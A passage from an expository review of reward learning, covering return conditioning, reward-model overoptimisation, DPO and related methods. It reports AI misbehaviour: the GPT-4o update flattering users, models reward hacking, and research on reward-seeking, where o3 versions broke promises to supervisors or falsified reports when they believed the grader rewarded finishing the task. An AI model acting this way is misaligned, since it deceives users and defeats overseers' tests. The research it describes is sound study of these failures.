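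Progress is much faster when the actions' success rates differ more. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, where one action succeeds 99% of the time and the other 1%, the old policy succeeds only about 2% of the time. One round of success conditioning raises this to 50%, and a second would raise it to 98%. The first round is a 25-fold improvement, though they presented it as a failure because 50% falls far short of 99%.

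The formula for π₊ also explains why the method is cautious. The method can never introduce an action that the old policy would never take, and since Q is at most 1, it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/V. If the old policy succeeds half the time, no action can more than double in probability in one round. Staying this close to earlier behaviour is part of the argument that conditioning is safer than unrestrained maximisation.

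Although success conditioning uses a supervised loss, it is also closely related to reinforcement learning. Russo shows that the first gradient step towards imitating the successes points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. If the agent collects fresh trajectories after every step, the two methods are the same apart from the step size. They differ when the developer takes many steps on one batch. Success conditioning then keeps moving towards a fixed target, π₊, for which the old trajectories remain the right data, whereas a policy gradient would need to correct for the trajectories having come from an earlier policy. Reusing old trajectories is useful when running trials takes more resources than training, and it is one attraction of fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers.

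In practice, a network only approximates π₊, and luck then causes a milder problem. The successful trajectories include lucky events, so the policy trains on a different mix of states from the one it will encounter in use. This mismatch doesn't arise for a language model that only adds tokens. For such a model, if the average loss per trajectory is 0.02 above the minimum, the success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

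### A return target is a proxy

The gambling game is consistent with these results. The player who generated the data averaged (1 − 2.5 − 5)/3, or about −2.17. A policy that imitated only the plays that paid 1 still lost money, but it raised the average to −0.17. As in Russo's example, imitation improved on the original policy but didn't reach the best one.

The same reasoning applies to Connect Four. Suppose the careful player in the data always won and the player who stacked the right-hand column won 20% of the time. A sixth of the wins would then come from the second player. A policy that copied the two styles in those proportions would win about 87% of its games, compared with 60% in the data, but it would still gamble on the right-hand column in one game out of six.

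Conditioning does harm when the definition of success is a poor proxy for the average return. Yang and colleagues give the example of one action that always pays 10 and another that has a 1% chance of paying 100. If the data contain both actions equally often, the average return is 5.5. A policy given a target return of 100 always chooses the second action, so its average return falls to 1.

Russo describes a way to avoid this, which is to scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The chance of success then equals the average scaled return, so the guarantee applies. In the example, the sure action succeeds 10% of the time and the gamble 1% of the time. Imitating the successes means taking the sure action 10 times out of 11, which raises the average return to about 9.2.

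Learning from these faithful labels can be slow, and a stricter definition of success sometimes works better. Russo's illustration has 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, with rewards that average 0.5 but are mostly close to 0 or 1. With faithful labels, the reliable action looks 1.8 times as good as the others. If success means a reward above 0.8, the reliable action looks three times as good, because it succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile action succeeds about 30% of the time. But if success means a reward above 0.99, a volatile action is about four times as likely to succeed as the reliable one, and imitating success makes the policy worse. Raising the threshold can therefore speed up learning, but a threshold that is too high favors volatile actions. The right level depends on the spread of rewards,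 which the developer may not know.

### Recent repairs

Another source of false success is a weak opponent. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, deal with games that involve both chance and an opponent who plays to win. In their main example, two safe actions pay 8 whatever happens. After the risky action, the opponent can send the player to a position worth 15, or to a lottery with a 90% chance of a position worth 5 and a 10% chance of the one worth 15. A good opponent chooses the lottery, so the risky action is worth

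0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6

The data came from players who moved at random, so the risky action often led to 15. A Decision Transformer given a high target tends to copy the risky action from those games. An earlier fix accounted for the opponent's play but not for how likely each outcome was, so a rare 15 could still lead it to choose the risky action. The new method, CART, labels each action with its average value against the opponent's best reply, which is 6 for the risky action and 8 for the safe ones. It had the best worst-case results of the three methods across five small artificial games, but Tang and colleagues did not test it on anything larger.

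Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, address a different fault. They found that return-conditioned models often respond weakly to the target, and that on the half-cheetah task the models behave almost the same whatever the target is. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains a Q-function alongside the policy. It changes the target slightly and penalises the policy if a higher target leads to an action with a lower Q-value.

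| Measure | Decision Transformer | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between target and actual score, nine walking and running datasets | 21.4 | 9.0 |
| Score in a medium-sized maze | 4.3 | 85.6 |

The maze result suggests the Q-function largely solves the stitching problem, since several other return-conditioned methods had failed on the same maze. A standard value-based algorithm scored 71.2 there. The tests provide little evidence about the problem of luck, because these tasks involve hardly any.

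Both repairs estimate average values, which the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid, and this brings back some of the old difficulties. Yang and Zhang report that in mazes where the only reward is for reaching the goal, their method is stable only if they first obtain a reliable Q-function, which they did with an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

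## 2022 onwards: what happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

When Stiennon and colleagues optimised their summaries too strongly against an early reward model, the summaries got worse. This is called overoptimisation, in which the policy keeps raising the learned reward after true quality has stopped improving. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

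A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still fail when it is optimised against, because optimisation favours the answers that the model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly but gives its top score to a bad answer that turns up once in 1,000. It would be about 99.9% accurate on a random sample of answers. But if a developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the bad answer is among them and gets picked.

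*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of error in a reward model's scores. One kind is noise. If true quality and the noise both follow normal distributions with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Other errors appear only outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of error to be the main reason true quality eventually falls.

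### A simulated judge

Measuring where quality peaks would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

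They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, and measured how far each had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so it grows very slowly with the number of samples. It is 1.4 for 10 samples and only 10 for 60,000. The gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, followed these curves:

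- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they give way to losses. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 and takes about 147 samples.

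| Samples | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. Using 60,000 takes 6,000 times as much work and gives a worse result, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

These curves are averages over many questions, and the curves for single questions are much more erratic. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge (0.55 against 0.48). Most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The experiment can't count this as an error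 because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the example above, halving β would move the peak from a divergence of 4 to 16 and double its height to 1.2. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

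More comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and also a larger one before it did harm. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because a policy can change a great deal in ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. This is evidence that overoptimisation isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since it also occurs with best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy.

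Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that

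improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The second term depends on the number of relevant answers in the comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of N normal draws is typically about σ√(2 ln N) above average. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the second term is ln(2,000) ≈ 7.6, so letting the policy's divergence exceed 7.6 can't raise the bound and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the term to 9.9, but would increase the largest possible improvement by only 14%.

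Real answers are not independent draws, but the formula's shape still matched the experimental results. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A developer who wants to optimise harder therefore needs much more data for a small gain.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

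In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, showed that more feedback can also make a model's behaviour worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw the problem clearly by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

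OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

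For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer's combined score is higher by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer's is higher by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 points. Changing only the weights therefore makes the policy learn to flatter. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so no one outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

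Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model, but the trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that had helped to cause it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described as wrong.

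*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Gao and colleagues measured a different failure, in which proxy reward models copied the judge imperfectly and became more accurate with more labels. More thumbs-up data would not fix the GPT-4o failure, because even a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still reward flattery.

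### Asking for a good answer instead of the best one

To try to reduce overoptimisation, a developer could use return conditioning, with human ratings as the returns, and ask the model for answers with a rating that is high but that human writers regularly achieve. Supporters expect these answers to exploit raters' weaknesses less than the highest-scoring answers would.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares this to making a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier gives it the highest possible "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator trained on captioned pictures and given the caption "cat" produces an ordinary cat.

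How strongly the method optimises the reward depends on how the developer specifies the reward they want. The same essay describes three options: a fixed target, a percentile of past scores such as the 95th, or a rule that weights each answer in proportion to the exponential of its reward. The last has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so it optimises the reward no less strongly.

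Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10 points more than the others, which all score about the same. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the exponential rule multiplies the odds of this answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the policy gives it more than 99% of the time. Sampling from the top 5% of answers multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 20, so this answer appears at most 20 times in a million. This is the limit Russo found for success conditioning, with "success" meaning a score in the top 5%. Best-of-20 sampling has the same limit, because an answer can win only if it is among the 20 draws. The protection comes from selecting less strongly, which doesn't require conditioning.

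It also wears off if the model keeps learning from its own best answers. After four rounds of keeping the top 5%, the flawed answer could make up 16% of the output, and a fifth round would leave nothing else. The essay replies that new behaviour would become common gradually, giving people time to notice it and rate it down. In this example, though, the flawed answer would go from under 1% of the output to all of it in two rounds.

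Critics have also questioned whether the two approaches differ as much as supporters think. Both produce a network that gives probabilities for the next token, and reinforcement learning doesn't find the highest-scoring policy in practice. Developers also look at samples and can discard a model that only scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward model.

The disagreement extends to the variety of answers. With a weak KL penalty, reinforcement learning pushes towards a single best answer, whereas conditioning should preserve the whole range of answers with a given rating, which would help someone who wants several drafts to choose from. But OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, an earlier language model, to imitate highly rated samples, and it still seems to have lost so much variety that observers wrongly blamed RLHF. Supporters of conditioning answer that OpenAI released few details of that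 training, and that too many passes over the data might explain the loss. One poorly documented model can't settle the question, but it is a reason to doubt that avoiding reinforcement learning is enough to keep answers varied.

Conditioning also has drawbacks. The model has to predict answers at every rating, which is harder than producing good ones. It also needs examples of acceptable behaviour to start from, and without further training on its own attempts, it can't do much better than the best people in its data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback only needs people who can judge the result.

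### What each safeguard prevents

Developers have several other ways to limit overoptimisation, and they address different faults.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Drift towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from | Errors on familiar answers |
| Best-of-n | How much more likely any one answer can become (at most n times) | Any overrated answer that turns up among the n |
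| Several reward models | Errors that only some of the models make | Errors they share |
| Fresh labels | Ignorance about the policy's new answers | Raters' own mistakes |

The KL penalty helped less than expected in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The proxy score, however, was higher with the penalty at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. A penalty can still be a convenient way to stop in time, but the developer has to find the right strength and cannot tell from the reward model's score when quality has started to fall.

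An ensemble, or group of reward models, helps when its members score the same answer differently. If three of them score a bad answer at 9, 2 and 3, a developer who uses the lowest score gives it a 2, and the policy earns little reward for producing it. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. But three models trained on the same thumbs-up data would probably all score flattery too highly.

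Fresh labels are the most direct remedy for unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues estimated their value by dividing the distance d into k equal steps and using a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. With α = 0.6, β = 0.25 and d = 4, one reward model used for the whole distance gives 4 × (0.6 − 0.25 ln 4) = 1.01, while two reward models, each used for half of it, give 2 × 2 × (0.6 − 0.25 ln 2) = 1.71. The score is higher because each new reward model lets the policy start again on the steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it can't hold indefinitely because it implies unlimited gains from ever more frequent relabelling.

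None of these measures would have reliably prevented the GPT-4o failure, because the feedback itself favoured flattery. Stopping training sooner would have made the flattery milder, but removing its cause meant changing what the feedback measured or how much weight it had.

### What the trained model comes to pursue

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended goal. In one experiment, a program earned a reward for collecting a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. The reward was accurate, but in training, running to the right earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

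*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a more worrying substitute, called reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model used in training, an automatic test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. In one example, a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

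Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick, which a program can do without being a reward-seeker. For example, it might skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about its grader. A reward-seeker might behave perfectly as long as it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour, so ordinary tests can't identify it.

Højmark and colleagues' solution was to change the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour followed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents indicated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents indicated the reverse. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.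 The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero if neither party's preferences affected the model's choices, and negative if the model followed the other authority's preferences instead. Without the opposing authority, a model that learned that graders like comprehensions might start using them because it inferred that users like them too.

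The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same pattern appeared with honesty, which matters more than coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same however the documents described the grader, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A developer who saw only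 the honest answers could easily mistake the late version for a model that keeps its promises.

The researchers tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. A second model, Kimi K2.5, learned to hack less strongly, and its gap changed far less. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. This test also shows that imitating suitable examples, and not only reinforcement learning, can produce a model that sides with its grader.

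The o3 result comes from a single training run and may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect.

Variety in the training tasks may partly explain why models learn to seek reward. A habit such as always using a certain coding trick earns reward in only a few kinds of task, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. If there are 100 kinds of task, training strengthens a habit specific to one kind on about 1% of the tasks, and the general strategy on all of them. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at the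 start, the more variety this takes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) aims to test such arguments with measurements. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on more than one reinforcement learning set-up.

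If training does make models seek reward, better reward models would solve only part of the problem. Correcting a reward that favours flattery removes the incentive to flatter, but a reward-seeking model would adapt to the new grader and might behave differently where it expected no grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards. They recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training, because a finished model that has learned to satisfy its graders may also do well on these tests.

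## 2023 onwards: training on preferences without reinforcement learning

In RLHF, training the policy against the reward model takes most of the work and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip this step. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference comparisons, with the kind of loss normally used to fit a reward model.

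### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Because the normalising sum Z(x) is impractical to compute, Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in the opposite direction, to write the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms gives

ln π*(y | x) = ln π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

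and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β ln(π*(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)) − β ln(π*(B | x)/π_ref(B | x))

The probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of this difference, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Putting the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π* turns the usual reward-model loss into a loss for the policy:

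loss = −Σ ln σ(β ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

A network can compute each of these probabilities from an existing answer, so training doesn't require generating text. It uses two networks, the policy and the reference, instead of the four that PPO needs.

The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward in the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not the answer, so they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy.

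### One comparison in numbers

Take the earlier example of a reference policy that gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with β = 0.5. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted chance of preferring the good answer is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose a person chooses the good answer, and training moves the policy until it gives each answer half the time. The implicit rewards are then

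- Good answer: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80
- Dull answer: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29

The difference is 1.10, so the predicted chance is 75% and the loss is 0.29.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β times the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. In the example, the weight falls from 0.25 to 0.125 as the prediction improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

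If people choose the good answer 88% of the time, the opposing pushes balance when the policy gives it 86% of the time. RLHF aims for this same policy when the good answer's reward is higher by 2. But if every label favours the good answer, the loss keeps falling, as it does for a reward model, until the dull answer's probability reaches zero, whatever β is. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so β alone may not keep the policy near the reference.

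In the first experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. When the task was to write positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO could train on the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In dialogue, DPO did as well as choosing the best of 128 samples.

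### When the environment answers back

DPO's derivation treats a whole answer as one decision. An assistant that searches the web or talks to a user makes several, and the replies it gets in between may depend on chance. The best policy under a KL penalty then satisfies, at each step,

β ln(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where V includes the penalty on later steps. Adding this up over an episode without discounting gives

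total reward = Σ β ln(π*/π_ref) + V(start) + Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

When two episodes start from the same request, V(start) cancels, just as Z(x) did, but the last sum remains. That sum measures how much better or worse than average the environment's replies turned out to be. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) traces an extra term in the derivation to the randomness of these replies, and states that its multi-turn DPO loss is valid only when the same history always brings the same reply. This condition holds for a calculator but not for a human user.

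Suppose a search returns a useful page half the time and a useless page otherwise, and the rest of the episode is worth 4 after a useful page and 0 after a useless one. The average is 2, so the luck term is +2 or −2. If two episodes differ only in this luck, people who judge by results will prefer the lucky one 98% of the time. The DPO loss can account for that preference only through the assistant's actions, so training makes what the assistant wrote after the useful page more likely and what it wrote after the useless page less likely, even if both were the best possible responses.

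Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the luck term by assuming that people judge decisions by their regret. Regret is the negative of the advantage under the best policy, and in maximum causal entropy reinforcement learning that advantage has a simple form:

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

where α sets the weight on entropy. The probability of preferring one clip to another is therefore

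P(A over B) = σ(α Σ_A γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) − α Σ_B γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ))

and the policy can again be trained by classification. The formula contains no transition probabilities because the advantage already averages over what might happen next. It therefore works in any Markov decision process, and DPO is the special case of single actions taken in the same state. But the method is only as good as its assumption about people. If they reward lucky outcomes, it will mistake luck for skill, as DPO does.

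Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. Trained on sparse comparisons, it did better on five of the six tasks than a method that learned a reward and then used offline reinforcement learning. When the policies worked from camera images, the two methods were about equal with sparse comparisons, but contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. PPO did not consistently beat it, despite 3.84 million extra steps of practice. All the labels were synthetic and followed the regret model, so these tests could not show what happens when people judge differently.

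A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset. Because there were so few labels, the researchers first fitted a model to predict the person's choices between clips, then used it to label many more pairs. Contrastive preference learning scored 109 on one hopping task, where two methods based on reinforcement learning scored 87 and 89, but it scored 48 on one walking task, where they scored 72 and 77. The researchers suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that did not match the regret model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapted contrastive preference learning to safe offline training, adding a KL penalty.

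Episodes of different lengths cause another problem. If each step contributes its own ln Z, an episode of five steps has two more of these terms than an episode of three, and the extra two don't cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) penalises changes in how often the agent visits each state-action pair, which makes Z the same in every state, and then corrects for length so that Z cancels. The resulting loss gives early steps more weight. With γ = 0.9, the weights in a three-step episode are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) also allows conversations of different lengths, and treats users' messages and tools' replies as states, so that only the assistant's turns count as actions.

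### A puzzle about information

For single answers, where chance plays no part, DPO appears to make reinforcement learning unnecessary. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is odd that developers kept using it. A reward model fitted to comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The policy's new answers add no such information, because the reward model, not a person, labels them. The argument that practice teaches a learner to recover from mistakes is also weaker for a language model that cannot delete what it has written.

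They also proved that reinforcement learning on a learned reward can produce the same policy as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons. Suppose the possible reward models are exactly those that score an answer by its log-probability under some policy. Fitting one to the comparisons gives a reward r(y) = ln π̂(y) for some policy π̂. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then looks for the policy proportional to exp(r(y)), which is π̂. Fitting a policy directly to the comparisons also gives π̂. The same holds with a reference policy if the policies being trained include the best ones. The result requires exact optimisation, but it doesn't depend on how much data there is or which answers the data cover.

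A related theorem covers a simplified version of SPIN, a method that treats a demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In this version, the model's own answers contribute nothing to the average update, so that update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

Experiments don't match this theory. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned network, with one extra layer in the reward model to output a score, and were trained on the same comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO. Offline and online training used the same loss, settings and number of training steps, so only the data differed.

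Across three training runs, with GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than those from offline DPO, whatever fraction of the comparisons the team used. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The online policies did better on the mathematical objective too, so they had not just learned to produce summaries that GPT-4o rates highly. This is good evidence that combining a reward model with fresh samples can help, but it isn't evidence about PPO, because every run used DPO as the optimiser.

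### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations. One is that fresh answers are valuable in themselves because they reveal the policy's current mistakes. But the corrections have to come from a reward model trained on the old data, and with unlimited computing power, a developer could work out the best policy for that reward model without sampling any answers. This argument concerns only what is possible in principle, so fresh answers may still help in practice.

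Another possibility is that offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples helps DPO but doesn't close the gap with online methods. Some methods with no reference policy also perform well, and the summarisation experiments used the same form of regularisation for online and offline training.

Online training might instead be an easier optimisation problem. Extra samples could reduce the computation needed, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. If so, adding more samples should help further, but nearly tripling the online training set with additional prompts hardly changed the win rate.

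Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset from a single policy's answers and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online training still improved the policy already trained with offline DPO, but online training from the original fine-tuned model only matched offline DPO. The variety of the data may therefore explain part of the gap.

The fifth explanation is that reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately. Ordinary reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards at picking the best of many new summaries. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data. That general accuracy may account for their advantage on new summaries, but it doesn't explain why the same network learns more from the same data when it is trained as a reward model than when it is trained with DPO.

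### Judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that, for many tasks, a program that judges answers well is simpler than one that produces good answers. For example, a program that judges a path through a maze only has to check that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a program that finds the path has to choose the correct turn at every junction.

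A policy's log-probabilities can serve as a reward, but they must capture much more than the quality of finished answers. The probability of the first word must reflect how good all the possible continuations are, which makes it more like a Q-value than a reward. DPO's loss looks like reward learning, but the network has to learn the policy, which is harder than learning a reward. Getting a policy from a reward takes reinforcement learning, while the implicit reward can be computed from a policy with just a logarithm.

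On this view, online training works because neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Fitting a reward model finds a simple reward, so policy training only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that if DPO could search only the smaller set, it would find the same policy as RLHF, under assumptions like those of the earlier theorem. They knew of no practical way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model first.

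Summaries seem easier to judge than to write. In experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

They then removed the difference in difficulty in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, so writing one took almost no planning. Online training then raised the win rate by only about 1 point. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and a writer who knew it could just copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this score, even though there was still room to improve, since a further round of offline training helped slightly.

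The explanation predicts both results, but they have other possible causes. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the comparisons cover a larger share of them. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the human summary of a new post, so its rankings may have been poor. The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough data, but the experiments showed no sign of this. Swamy and colleagues reply that the dataset may be much too small.

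### Answers missing from the data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to coverage, which is how well the answers in the data represent those the trained policy might give. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. The table shows two policies that DPO cannot distinguish.

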